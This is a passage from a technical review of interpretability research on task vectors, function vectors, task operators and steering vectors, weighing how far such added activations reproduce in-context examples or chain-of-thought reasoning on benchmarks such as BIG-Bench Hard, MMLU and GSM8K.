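Dai and Fan then looked for the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. At every depth they checked, they could recover it from the last token of the prompt using a linear readout, which estimates the count as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state. The rounded estimate was right 69–96% of the time in early layers but became less accurate in later ones. Beyond the counting capacity, the estimate from the earliest layer still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the estimate from the last layer fell.

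They made three kinds of change to find out which of this information the model uses:

| Change | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Move the count up or down at the last token only | almost none in any of the six models |
| Move the count at every item, from the middle layers on | changes in three models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift |
| Replace the states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from another row | in 26 of 51 test cases across three models, the count continues exactly from the other row's total |

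The count can therefore be read at the last token, but changing it there has no effect. Similarly, a classifier could find task information at many tokens where copying the state did nothing. The second change affected three models, whose later layers seem to read the count from the items themselves. It did not affect the other three, so it is less clear how they carry the count. Random shifts of the same size had little effect.

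This experiment changes the running total but keeps the task the same, and Dai and Fan did not extract or add task vectors. A vector for counting wouldn't need to contain the total, only to make the model count. But it might be added too late, because a task vector normally enters at the last token, after the model has processed the items. This wouldn't matter if the model keeps a count of whatever it reads, since the vector would only have to make it report that number. The vector would be too late if the model starts counting only when the prompt requires it. Nobody appears to have tested which is the case.

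Late arrival might explain the counting tasks that transferred poorly in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. A limit of 50 items can't explain them, because their lists had only three words.

Counting identical items is only a partial substitute for BBH. The closest BBH task is tracking shuffled objects, and Dai and Fan tested a version with four objects and an increasing number of swaps. Without written reasoning, models that counted further also tended to track objects through more swaps, with a rank correlation of 0.66 across 22 models. However, most of this correlation came from differences between companies, and it fell to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models.

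Evidence from the model's internal states is a little more direct. In Gemma 4 26B, the researchers replaced the states at the last swap with those from a different puzzle. The model's answers moved towards the other puzzle in 28–59% of questions, compared with 13–39% for a control replacement. Although the two puzzles differed in their first swap, the model still reported that swap correctly from its own text every time, so the replacement affected the tracked positions and not the model's reading of the text. This result comes from one model, and the two ranges overlap.

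The resemblance between counting and tracking largely disappears once the model can reason in writing. Reasoning raised tracking capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6. Across 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median counting capacity was the same in both modes. When tracking, a model can write down that Claire now has the yellow ball and continue from the next swap. But when it counts identical items, it has no reliable way to link a written total to its place in the row. So counting is a reasonable stand-in for BBH's tracking task under answer-only prompting, but a poor one under chain-of-thought prompting.

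The lists in BBH's fruit-counting task are far shorter than 50 items and contain other objects. When Dai and Fan mixed the items to be counted with distractors, accuracy on immediate answers fell to between 10% and 48%, even for totals that the same models easily reached with identical items. For the fruit-counting task, deciding what to count may matter more than how far the model can count. Most other BBH tasks, such as recommending a film or putting adjectives in order, need no running total.

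### Richer representations

Using several blended examples instead of one seems to help only a little. Dong and colleagues replaced the state at each arrow in a few-shot prompt with a different task vector, instead of replacing only the state at the last arrow. This raised accuracy on the mixed two-way tasks by one to two percentage points over the single vector. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.5%. The gain is too small to suggest that the number of vectors was the main problem.

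Another remedy is to let the change depend on the query. Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, trained a small network to do this in two sizes of GPT-2. The network calculates a different vector for each query from a summary of ten examples and the model's current state on the query. The table compares its results on held-out words in GPT-2 Large with those of a fixed trained vector.

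| Task | Fixed trained vector | Vector depends on the query | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to "-ing" form | 57% | 83% | 82% |
| Present to past | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| Past to present | 62% | 89% | 18% |
| Singular to plural | 45% | 41% | 67% |
| Antonyms | 42% | 30% | 70% |

A vector can replace examples for some pairs of words that a model has to memorise. In larger models, an ordinary task vector works well for matching countries to their capitals, and Llama 7B scored 0.73 with one even on mixed antonyms. Jhingran therefore concludes too broadly that vectors can replace examples for productive rules, such as adding "-ing", but not for memorised pairs. Low scores in GPT-2 may reflect how weakly that model has memorised the pairs.

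The experiment also doesn't test the two-way problem, because each direction was a separate task and the summary of the examples identified which one to do. Accuracy fell to 6% or less when the network received the summary for the wrong task, and was close to zero on tasks it hadn't trained on. The network had learned to choose and apply known operations, but not to work out a new one from examples.

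The task operator of Xiong and colleagues needs no training. It reproduces the equation $u = w\,u' + b$, in which the examples shrink a head's usual output $u'$ by a factor $w$ and add a contribution $b$. The equation follows exactly from how attention works, because a head's attention to earlier tokens always adds up to one. Attention to the examples therefore reduces attention to all the other tokens in equal proportion, and $w$ is the share left for those tokens.

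Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives 75% of its attention to the examples, so $w = 0.25$, and the examples contribute $b = (1, 1)$.

| Query | Output without examples | With $b$ added | With the operator | Change made by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Japan | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, 1.5) | (1, −0.5) |

Adding $b$ changes both outputs by the same amount, but the operator also removes three quarters of whatever the head was already producing, so it changes them by different amounts. It can therefore weaken a model's default behaviour, such as continuing "Peru" with a neighbouring country, even if the researcher doesn't know what that behaviour is.

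Xiong and colleagues tested whether the operator needs both scaling and addition, applying it only at the fixed words of the prompt in Qwen3 4B. With both, accuracy was 67% on translation and 100% on converting words to upper case. With either alone, even after refitting, both scores fell to zero. A fixed addition can work without scaling, since an ordinary function vector scored 95% on the upper-case task in the same model. Addition alone probably failed here because adding something to every head in every layer overwhelms the model unless the heads' usual outputs also shrink.

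The equation is exact for a single query, but the operator uses averages of $w$ and $b$ over other queries, so its result is approximate. Averaging over more queries brought the results closer to those of the few-shot prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, going from 8 to 32 queries raised accuracy on removing duplicates from 20% to 28%, compared with 38% for the few-shot prompt. On reversing a list, it lowered accuracy from 56% to 52%, compared with 48% for the few-shot prompt. This is fairly good evidence that the operator reproduces the effect of the examples rather than simply raising accuracy.

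Very long prompts cause a different problem. As the number of examples grows, $w$ approaches zero and the operator becomes less reliable. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by making an operator from each batch of eight examples and averaging the results.

An operator is also much larger than a vector. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, it contains about 132,000 numbers for each kind of position where it acts, compared with 4,096 in one vector. Its advantage could come from scaling, from acting in every layer, or from changing more positions. That advantage isn't always large. Across ten random choices of examples, the operator averaged 64% on removing duplicates in Qwen3 8B, compared with 56% for a function vector.

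For tasks with a running state, the most useful difference is probably that an operator acts on the input tokens as the model reads them, so it could affect a count or the position of a ball before the last token. But an operator only reproduces the effect that examples have within the model's usual layers. If a model loses track of the balls after three swaps even with the examples in its prompt, an operator made from those examples would not correct the error.

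## What carries the task when the model reasons in writing?

A model that solves BIG-Bench Hard's ball puzzle in writing can record who holds which ball after each swap, so no single internal state has to encode the whole procedure. If a vector improves written reasoning, it may represent something more general than the puzzle.

### Why models usually answer BBH with a chain of thought

When Suzgun and colleagues introduced BBH in 2022, chain-of-thought prompts gave higher average accuracy than direct answers, so chain-of-thought became the usual way to run the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the original results and found that Codex gained more than InstructGPT or PaLM. Most of its gain came from algorithmic tasks such as evaluating logical expressions. On tasks closer to ordinary language, the improvement was modest, and accuracy fell on some of them.

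This fits *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which states that the method helps most when the problem needs several steps, the model is large, and making models larger has brought little improvement by itself.

The worked examples don't have to be correct. Schaeffer and colleagues found mistakes in at least three of the original handwritten prompts. One prompt copied −41 as −61, multiplied it by −3 and still got 123, the right answer for −41. Since Codex also benefited from examples with deliberately invalid logic, the examples may mainly show the model that it should write out steps and roughly what they should look like.

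### Storing intermediate results in the text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential work before each token. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied how writing gets around this limit. Their tasks all update a state $s$ with one input item $x$ at a time:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the parity task, the model has to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes the states 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last 1 means "odd". The other tasks are copying a sequence and repeatedly applying the rule "multiply by the next number and add one" modulo 11.

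Cabannes and colleagues trained very small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on sequences of up to 32 items. To write each new state, a trained model typically works as follows:

1. The first head attends to the marker at the end of the input, which shows where the written states begin.
2. The first multilayer perceptron compares that position with the current one to work out which step comes next.
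3. The second head attends to the input item for that step.
4. The second multilayer perceptron combines this item with the state the model has just written, and outputs the new state.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. Accuracy stayed perfect when they blocked all other attention, but fell to near chance when they blocked attention to either head's main target. The attention pattern doesn't depend on the rule $F$. After training a model to copy, they retrained only its second perceptron on parity, and the model reached 100% accuracy within 20 passes through the data. In other cases, parts of the second attention head also helped to compute $F$.

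Iteration heads resemble induction heads in that both retrieve earlier tokens, but induction heads find them by matching content and iteration heads find them by position. Function-vector heads are less similar to iteration heads because their output helps specify the task, while an iteration head mostly supplies the next piece of data, whatever the task is.

These small models learned each rule in training, so they didn't have to infer it from a prompt. A large language model that meets a new rule in its prompt still needs to represent $F$, and a function vector could in principle do that one step at a time. Cabannes and colleagues suggest that large models contain similar circuits for multi-step reasoning, but didn't look for them. A one-layer transformer could also learn to write the right steps for parity, so iteration heads weren't the only solution even in their small models.

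Writing may also help because, as *Why think step by step?* (2023) proposes, training texts mostly discuss closely related things together. A model may have seen few texts that connect a question about France directly to its answer, but many that connect France to Paris and Paris to the answer. Naming Paris first lets it use both connections. This benefit would have little to do with the number of layers.

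*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the opposing view that the important work happens in the model's hidden states, citing evidence that models can recall and use an intermediate fact without writing it down. The paper concedes that some of the experiments it cites compare methods that used unequal amounts of computation. The two views are partly compatible, because a model that stores its results in writing must still compute each one internally.

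### Which heads support written reasoning in larger models

Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, looked for these internal steps in Llama 2 7B. They used puzzles with invented words so that the model could not rely on facts from its training. In one puzzle, all tumpuses are bright, every lempus is a tumpus and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. The prompt also contained solved examples. The researchers divided the written solution into ten subtasks of three kinds: deciding what to consider next, copying a statement, and drawing a conclusion from two statements.

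They found that the heads they had identified as important for drawing conclusions supported all ten subtasks, and that fewer of them were needed. They had expected each kind of subtask to use its own heads. The model kept more than 90% of its accuracy with about 400 of its 1,024 heads left. That is a far larger share than the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads that make up a function vector, although running a whole task naturally requires more heads than triggering one.

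Dutta and colleagues think the shared heads work much like induction heads, because concluding that A is C from "A is B" and "B is C" requires matching a pattern and copying a word. They infer this from what the subtasks require, which is weaker evidence than the prefix-matching test for induction heads or the causal test for function-vector heads.

The model finds the next word in several places at once. Heads in the first half of the network move information between related words, and heads in the second half write the answer. Some of these later heads take the answer from the question, and others take it from the steps already written. When the model draws a conclusion, it relies partly on its own earlier steps, which is expected if the text stores intermediate results. Heads also attend more strongly to the matching step in the solved examples, much as function-vector heads attend to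 the examples' answers. This similarity suggests that a vector for each step might be easier to find than one for the whole puzzle.

Other heads matter because the model has to keep attending to earlier text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long document and asked the model about it. They looked for heads whose strongest attention was on a word of the hidden sentence as the model wrote that word. Only about 3–6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the words.

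The researchers then switched off these retrieval heads in Mistral 7B Instruct and tested it on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. Accuracy hardly changed when the model answered directly. When it reasoned in writing, accuracy fell sharply, and the model ignored important details of the question and made others up. Which heads matter on MMLU therefore depends partly on whether the model writes out its reasoning. The contrast is less informative on GSM8K because models of this size often solve few of its problems directly, so their accuracy could not fall much.

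Later studies found a smaller contrast between direct answers and written reasoning. In *DeCoRe* (2024), switching off retrieval heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct also made its direct answers on MuSiQue worse. When the prompt included the relevant documents, switching off only 20 heads made written reasoning worse than answering directly. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) used four reasoning benchmarks to test a model that processes images as well as text. Switching off the heads lowered accuracy by an average of 24.3 percentage points for direct answers and 38.8 points for written reasoning.

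Retrieval heads copy whatever information the context requires, but Wu, Wang and colleagues don't think they infer rules, as induction heads may. Like iteration heads, retrieval heads probably supply material for the task instead of representing it.

A model can also reason correctly and then fail to give the right letter. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes such a case on a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro. After the researchers switched off 25 heads that help turn retrieved information into the language of the answer, the model correctly calculated −9 but could not find the matching option. Switching off 25 ordinary retrieval heads did not cause such failures. An ablation on MMLU with written reasoning would therefore need to score the reasoning and the final letter separately.

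### Can a vector improve written reasoning?

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, adapted task vectors to problems with written solutions. They measured how the model's internal state at the answer tokens differed with and without the solution in the text, and averaged this difference over many problems. They then added the averaged vector at one layer throughout the model's reasoning on new problems.

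Their justification uses the same property of attention as Xiong and colleagues' task operator, with the written solution in place of the examples. The information a head takes from a single solution can include intermediate results, such as how many apples are left. Averaging over thousands of problems should remove most of these from the vector and leave what the solutions have in common.

The baseline already prompted the model to think step by step, so the vectors had to improve the model's reasoning, not just start it. Wu, Cai and colleagues also trained vectors to make the model behave as though the solution were in the text.

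| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH, easier | MATH, harder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, prompt only | 74.6% | 69.9% | 47.9% | 33.2% |
| with extracted vector | 78.2% | 72.0% | 49.7% | 35.3% |
| with trained vector | 83.5% | 71.9% | 50.9% | 35.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompt only | 77.4% | 62.0% | 34.6% | 44.6% |
| with extracted vector | 78.6% | 63.2% | 35.7% | 45.5% |
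| with trained vector | 78.2% | 63.8% | 36.4% | 46.2% |

Apart from the trained vector's nine-point gain on GSM8K in the Qwen model, these improvements are small. Each test had 1,000 questions, so a score has a standard error of about 1.3 to 1.6 points. The table shows each vector's result at its best layer, and picking the best layer after testing them all would produce a small apparent gain even if the vector did nothing useful. Averaged over layers, extracted vectors did worse than the prompt alone.

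Extracted vectors worked worst in the middle layers, where vectors for short tasks usually work best. On GSM8K, the Qwen model scored 78.2% with a vector extracted from layer 6 and added there, but only 66.3% when layer 14 was used for both. Adding the layer-6 vector at layer 14 gave 75.3%, so the problem seems to be the layer-14 vector. Wu, Cai and colleagues suggest that middle layers hold the details of each problem, which leaves little for an average to capture. Another possible reason is that they extracted the vectors at the answer tokens but added them while the model was still reasoning.

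### Can a vector make a model start reasoning?

The gains are much larger when the model would otherwise answer directly. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into a small number of active features. They looked for the features that differed most between direct and step-by-step prompts on 1,000 GSM8K problems. They then kept the direct prompt and strengthened a selected feature in one layer, only while the model produced its first token.

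They tested the same features on one of BBH's 23 tasks, which asks the model to work out the order of three objects from a few clues. The last column shows the share of the gap between direct answers and step-by-step prompting that the change closed on this task.

| Model | GSM8K: direct / steered / step by step | BBH task: direct / steered / step by step | Gap closed on BBH task |
|---|---|---|---|
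| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.5 / 73.3 / 79.3% | 50.8 / 61.6 / 77.2% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 46.7 / 88.8 / 96.1% | 94.0 / 93.6 / 100% | −7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 / 60.6 / 59.7% | 39.6 / 66.4 / 82.8% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 / 60.0 / 61.1% | 83.2 / 88.4 / 98.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 8.4 / 74.0 / 78.1% | 59.6 / 65.6 / 50.0% | – |
| Gemma 3 12B Instruct | 18.2 / 70.9 / 92.7% | 86.4 / 95.6 / 95.2% | 105% |

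On GSM8K, steering closed 71–102% of the gap. Results on the BBH task were weaker and more uneven, and two of the models had little room to improve. Still, a feature found on arithmetic problems helped most of the models with a logic puzzle. Steering directly affected only the first token, so the rest of the improvement had to come through the text that followed and through later tokens' attention to the changed position.

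The step-by-step scores for the Qwen models on GSM8K may be too low. The models' answers averaged 400 to 421 tokens on GSM8K and 508 to 510, with little variation, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This suggests a limit of about 512 tokens that cut off many answers. Such a limit would also explain why step-by-step prompting brought the Qwen models below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. He et al. instead conclude that GPQA depends little on multi-step reasoning.

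Control prompts suggest that the feature indicates that the model is about to reason, not whether it will reason well. A prompt that asked for words such as "First" and "Next" but no actual reasoning activated the feature even less than a direct prompt did. Prompts such as "Solve carefully" activated it strongly, sometimes more than an explicit request for steps did, but did not improve accuracy further.

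He and colleagues also tried an ordinary vector, the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K to 68.4%, close to the feature's result, but had almost no effect on Qwen3 4B. On the BBH task, it didn't lengthen the answers of any of the three models they tested.

In the opposite experiment, they suppressed 25 reasoning features in Qwen3 4B while it was reasoning step by step. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the BBH task. The answers stayed about as long, so the features apparently do more than make the model write at length. But suppressing 25 unrelated features equally strongly might also lower accuracy, so the drop alone doesn't prove that these features are specific to reasoning.

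### Vectors for checking and backtracking

Some newer models have had extra training to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These "thinking models" often question their own work or abandon one approach for another. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors for such habits from three thinking models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

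The researchers collected solutions to 500 problems of ten kinds, had GPT-4o label the sentences by reasoning habit, and made a vector for each habit by averaging the model's activity where it occurred. On 50 new problems, adding the vector for backtracking made the models change approach more often, and subtracting it made them change approach less often. The vectors for expressing uncertainty and testing examples had similar effects on those habits. The results show that the vectors can control how the models reason, but the researchers measured only how often each habit appeared, not whether the answers improved.

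A later study by some of the same researchers, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), did measure accuracy. It compared nine thinking models with the base models they came from. For each pair, the researchers grouped the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning and trained a vector for each kind in the base model. The base model then wrote the solution while the thinking model processed the same text. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activity determined which vector to add.

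This closed an average of about 76% of the gap between base and thinking models on three sets of maths problems, for four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct solutions. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, rose from 71.5% to 90.7% on GSM8K, compared with 93.4% for its thinking version. The vectors acted on only about 5–12% of tokens. The average was only 11% for four models that had instead learned from another model's written solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while copying another model's solutions teaches it new ones.

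Their controls used a small and a large model trained by reinforcement learning. On two of the sets, the full method closed about 77% of the gap in both models. Choosing the kind of reasoning at random reduced this to 20–28%, and random vectors made the base models worse. Steering at random places also harmed the small model, but closed 28% of the gap in the large one.

These are good controls, but the results also depend on the thinking model, which uses the problem and the solution so far to select when to steer the base model and with which vector. Some of the problem-specific information could therefore come from that selection. The researchers also warn that their categories are biased towards maths, which makes other benchmarks hard to test.

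### A way of working or a particular task?

A vector for a general way of working should help with many kinds of problem, provided that the prompt includes instructions. But a vector for a particular task should make the model do that task even without instructions, as the country–capital vector does with "Peru →".

The evidence so far supports representations that are general across tasks. In He and colleagues' study, features found on arithmetic helped with a logic puzzle, and features found on GPQA helped with arithmetic and the puzzle but not with GPQA itself. Backtracking and checking are also useful for many tasks, and Venhoff and colleagues extracted the vectors for these behaviours from a mixture of tasks.

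However, a single general signal is probably not the whole explanation. He and colleagues listed the 25 features that changed most on each benchmark, and their overlap scores imply that GSM8K and the BBH task shared only four. GPQA shared 11 with the BBH task and five with GSM8K. *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that long reasoning needs information about the subject as well as general reasoning patterns, so its method adds a representation suited to each problem's subject. But a subject such as physics is much broader than a task such as tracking swapped balls.

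In all of these experiments, the question remained in the prompt, so the vectors never had to supply the task. Whether a vector could do so remains untested. A researcher could test this by giving the model the ball puzzle's story without its final question and adding a vector from prompts that ask either who has the yellow ball or who made the most swaps. If the vectors supply the task, the model should write down the balls' positions with the first and count swaps with the second. If both only made it reason at greater length, they would represent a way of working rather than the task.

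## Can an added vector raise scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard?

In tests by several research groups, adding a vector to a model's activity often raised its scores on parts of MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The largest gains came from vectors trained on correct answers, but such vectors are weak evidence about what the model does on its own. Vectors extracted from the model's own activity helped less, and on multiple-choice questions much of their benefit probably came from getting the model to answer in the expected form.

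### Extracted vectors on multiple-choice questions

ELICIT (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a library of task vectors taken from prompts with 16 examples, and records the layer where each vector works best. For a new question, ELICIT retrieves a vector from similar questions and adds it at that layer, so the prompt needs no examples. I2CL (implicit in-context learning), also from 2025, compresses the examples into a context vector and adds it at every layer. I2CL extracts this vector without training, but it trains on correct answers to set how strongly to add it.

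Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, compared ELICIT and I2CL with their own method. They took ELICIT's scores from its original paper and ran I2CL themselves. The vectors came from twenty tasks, including four from BBH and the maths section of MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. They kept five more tasks for testing only, including MMLU's high school psychology questions and a BBH task about working out the order of five objects. The prompts contained an instruction, a question and lettered options, and ended with "A:", "Answer:" or "The answer is".

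On MMLU psychology, ELICIT raised Llama 3 8B's score from 54.2% to 70.0% and I2CL raised it to 75.0%, compared with 83.0% for a prompt with 16 retrieved examples. On the BBH task, ELICIT raised the score from 17.1% to 25.7% and I2CL raised it to 27.3%, compared with 48.3% with retrieved examples. The BBH scores with either vector are only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing among the five options, and with no more than 250 questions, a score near 26% has a standard error of almost three points.

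### Extracted vectors on maths problems

Xiong and colleagues tested the same methods in the same models on both short tasks and benchmarks, which allows a fairer comparison, although they did not use MMLU or BBH. They compared task vectors and function vectors with task operators, which reproduce the examples' effect on attention in every layer. Every benchmark prompt asked the model to think step by step, and the few-shot prompts contained eight examples. The table shows recovery, calculated from their scores, on one-word translation and on GSM8K's maths problems.

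| Model | Task vector: translation / GSM8K | Function vector: translation / GSM8K | Task operator: translation / GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 63% / 44% | 0% / −9% | 97% / 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72% / 47% | 53% / 15% | 98% / 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% / 8% | 60% / 38% | 102% / 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% / 8% | 90% / 9% | 101% / 90% |

Both kinds of single vector recovered less on GSM8K than on translation in every model, and the difference was very large in Llama 3.1 8B. Results were similar on MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems. In the two Qwen models, single vectors recovered 7–17% and task operators recovered 75–86%. The examples barely helped the Llama models on MATH500, so their recovery figures mean little.

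### Trained and fitted alternatives

Kang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Task Vectors, makes a new set of vectors for every question:

1. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the question. Its final state at the last token is a list of 768 numbers.
2. A linear map expands this list into 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each layer of the larger model.
3. The method scales these vectors down and adds them at the last token of the larger model's prompt.
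4. Training adjusts GPT-2 and the map so that the larger model gives the correct answer. The larger model's own weights stay fixed.

The training data were 90 questions from each of the 20 tasks. GPT-2 and the map together have nearly 240 million trainable parameters, so only what the method adds to the larger model is compact.

Other methods fall between extraction and training. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, start from the average outputs of the attention heads, as Todd and colleagues did. But instead of adding up a few selected heads, they use all of them and train a weight $\omega$ for each:

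$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

This gives a separate vector $v_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. Training adjusts the weights so that the model answers correctly on prompts with shuffled answers. GPT-J has 448 heads, so the method trains only 448 numbers, and every vector is still a mixture of outputs from the model's own heads. A good result would therefore be better evidence than one from an unrestricted trained vector, but training could still find a mixture that the model never uses. The study's language tasks are simple, such as antonyms, so its results don't show whether the weighting helps on harder benchmarks.

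Kwon and colleagues fit their linear map without using correct answers. They record the model's final state for 256 questions, with and without examples in the prompt, and fit the map to predict the difference between the two states using only the state without examples. Adding the predicted difference raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on eight classification datasets from 63.5% to 75.5%, compared with 82.7% for the few-shot prompt. The best version on GSM8K fit the map to every token of the answer and added a vector at each one, but it recovered only 23% of the gap between accuracy with and without examples.

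*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it reports results on both MMLU and BBH. As a model reads a prompt, it stores a key and a value for each token in every layer. Keys determine where attention heads attend, and values hold the information the heads copy. Context Tuning takes the stored keys and values for all the examples and trains them to improve the model's predictions, rather than compressing the task into one vector. While training on an example, it hides that example's own keys and values so that the model can't copy the answer.

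The table below collects the benchmark results. "Reasoning" combines four BBH tasks with ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. "Maths" combines the maths section of MMLU-Pro with MathQA. "Random prefix" means keys and values for 32 invented tokens, which Lu and colleagues initialised randomly and then trained.

| Method | Source of the added activity | Benchmark and model | Zero-shot | With method | Few-shot | Recovery |
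|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELICIT | extracted | MMLU psychology, Llama 3 8B | 54.2% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 55% |
| I2CL | extracted, trained strength | MMLU psychology, Llama 3 8B | 54.2% | 75.0% | 83.0% | 72% |
| ELICIT | extracted | BBH five objects, Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 25.7% | 48.3% | 28% |
| I2CL | extracted, trained strength | BBH five objects, Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 27.3% | 48.3% | 33% |
| ELICIT | extracted | Reasoning, Llama 3 8B | 31.6% | 46.7% | 56.0% | 62% |
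| Adaptive Task Vectors | trained | Reasoning, Llama 3 8B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 56.0% | 182% |
| ELICIT | extracted | Maths, Llama 3 8B | 14.0% | 19.1% | 26.7% | 40% |
| Adaptive Task Vectors | trained | Maths, Llama 3 8B | 14.0% | 25.8% | 26.7% | 93% |
| Task vector | extracted | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 41.3% | 80.1% | 8% |
| Function vector | extracted | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 41.7% | 80.1% | 9% |
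| Task operator | extracted | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 75.8% | 80.1% | 90% |
| Kwon and colleagues' map | fitted to few-shot activity | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 28.6% | 49.7% | 23% |
| Random prefix | trained | MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 35.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 76% |
| Context Tuning | extracted, then trained | MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 35.8% | 43.7% | 41.2% | 146% |
| Random prefix | trained | BBH, Llama 3 8B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 50.4% | 124% |
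| Context Tuning | extracted, then trained | BBH, Llama 3 8B | 40.9% | 57.9% | 50.4% | 179% |

The few-shot prompts contain 16 examples for MMLU, "Reasoning" and "Maths", 10 for BBH in Lu and colleagues' study, and 8 for GSM8K. For MMLU psychology and the five-objects task, the 16 examples were selected by a search for their similarity to the question. Some may have come from other tasks, in which case the few-shot scores understate what examples from the same task could achieve.

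### Why success with a trained vector is weaker evidence

Training adjusts the added vector to make the model give correct answers. If this works, later layers can respond usefully to the vector. But training does not favour vectors that match the activity the model would produce from examples or an instruction. A trained vector's success therefore shows that the model can be steered, which is a much weaker result than showing that it normally uses such a vector.

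High recovery is not enough to identify a task representation. The random prefix contained nothing that the model had worked out from the examples, yet after training it recovered 76% of the gap on MMLU and 124% on BBH. It is also far larger than a task vector. In Llama 3 8B, the keys and values for 32 tokens contain about two million numbers, compared with 4,096 in one vector.

Changing the model's weights gives similar scores. Lu and colleagues compared Context Tuning with test-time training, which briefly trains small weight adjustments on the examples before the model answers. Test-time training scored 43.6% on MMLU and 57.8% on BBH, each within 0.1 points of Context Tuning. We can't determine from these scores whether the added information is in the weights or in the model's activity, let alone in what form the model normally represents a task.

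Adaptive Task Vectors also work in a different part of the model from extracted task vectors, which usually work best in the middle layers. Kang and colleagues obtained an average of 62.1% on the 20 tasks when they added the adaptive vectors in every layer, 60.5% when they used only the first third of the layers, and 43.2% when they used only the middle third. So these trained vectors probably don't reproduce the signal that examples create in the middle layers.

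They also depend on having enough training data. Xiong and colleagues trained Adaptive Task Vectors for one-word translation in Qwen3 4B. Accuracy was 10.2% with 8 training examples, 25.0% with 32 and 48.4% with 128. The model itself reached 69.5% with only 8 examples in its prompt. If the method only had to find a representation that the model forms from 8 examples, it should not need so many more.

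Kwon and colleagues also fitted a map that uses a larger model's few-shot predictions to correct a smaller model. With corrections from Qwen 2.5 72B, the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on the eight classification datasets rose from 73.6% with its own map to 80.0%. Accuracy rose by almost 24 points on deciding whether a sentence is subjective. The improvement came from a different model's behaviour, so it can't be evidence that the smaller model already had the same representation.

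Context Tuning does provide some evidence about the model's own activity. Lu and colleagues also trained a random prefix with as many tokens as the examples, so the two methods adjusted equally many numbers and differed mainly in their starting point. Starting from the model's stored activity gave 43.7% on MMLU and 57.9% on BBH, compared with 38.8% and 52.8% from a random start. In five larger models with 12 to 32 billion parameters, short random prefixes scored 5 to 14 points lower on BBH than ordinary examples, while Context Tuning scored 3 to 6 points higher. The model's processing of the examples evidently produces something that training can improve but that is hard to reach from a random start. However, the stored keys and values contain the full examples, so this result doesn't show that the model compresses a BBH task into a small representation.

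Failure with a trained vector would be more informative, because if extensive training could not find any vector that works at a certain position and layer, the model probably doesn't rely on a single vector there.

### Better answers or a better format?

Some zero-shot scores in Kang and colleagues' comparison are below chance, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain them. Llama 3 8B scored 35.5% on four tasks about stereotypes and ethics, where guessing among the permitted answers would give about 46%. Mistral 7B scored 2.8% on the maths questions, where guessing would give roughly 15%. The models probably often gave answers that were not among the options.

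ELICIT raised Mistral's maths score from 2.8% to 20.3%, which closes 84% of the gap to the 16-example prompt. But 20.3% is only slightly better than guessing, so most of the gain could come from the model choosing a permitted letter, with very little improvement in maths.

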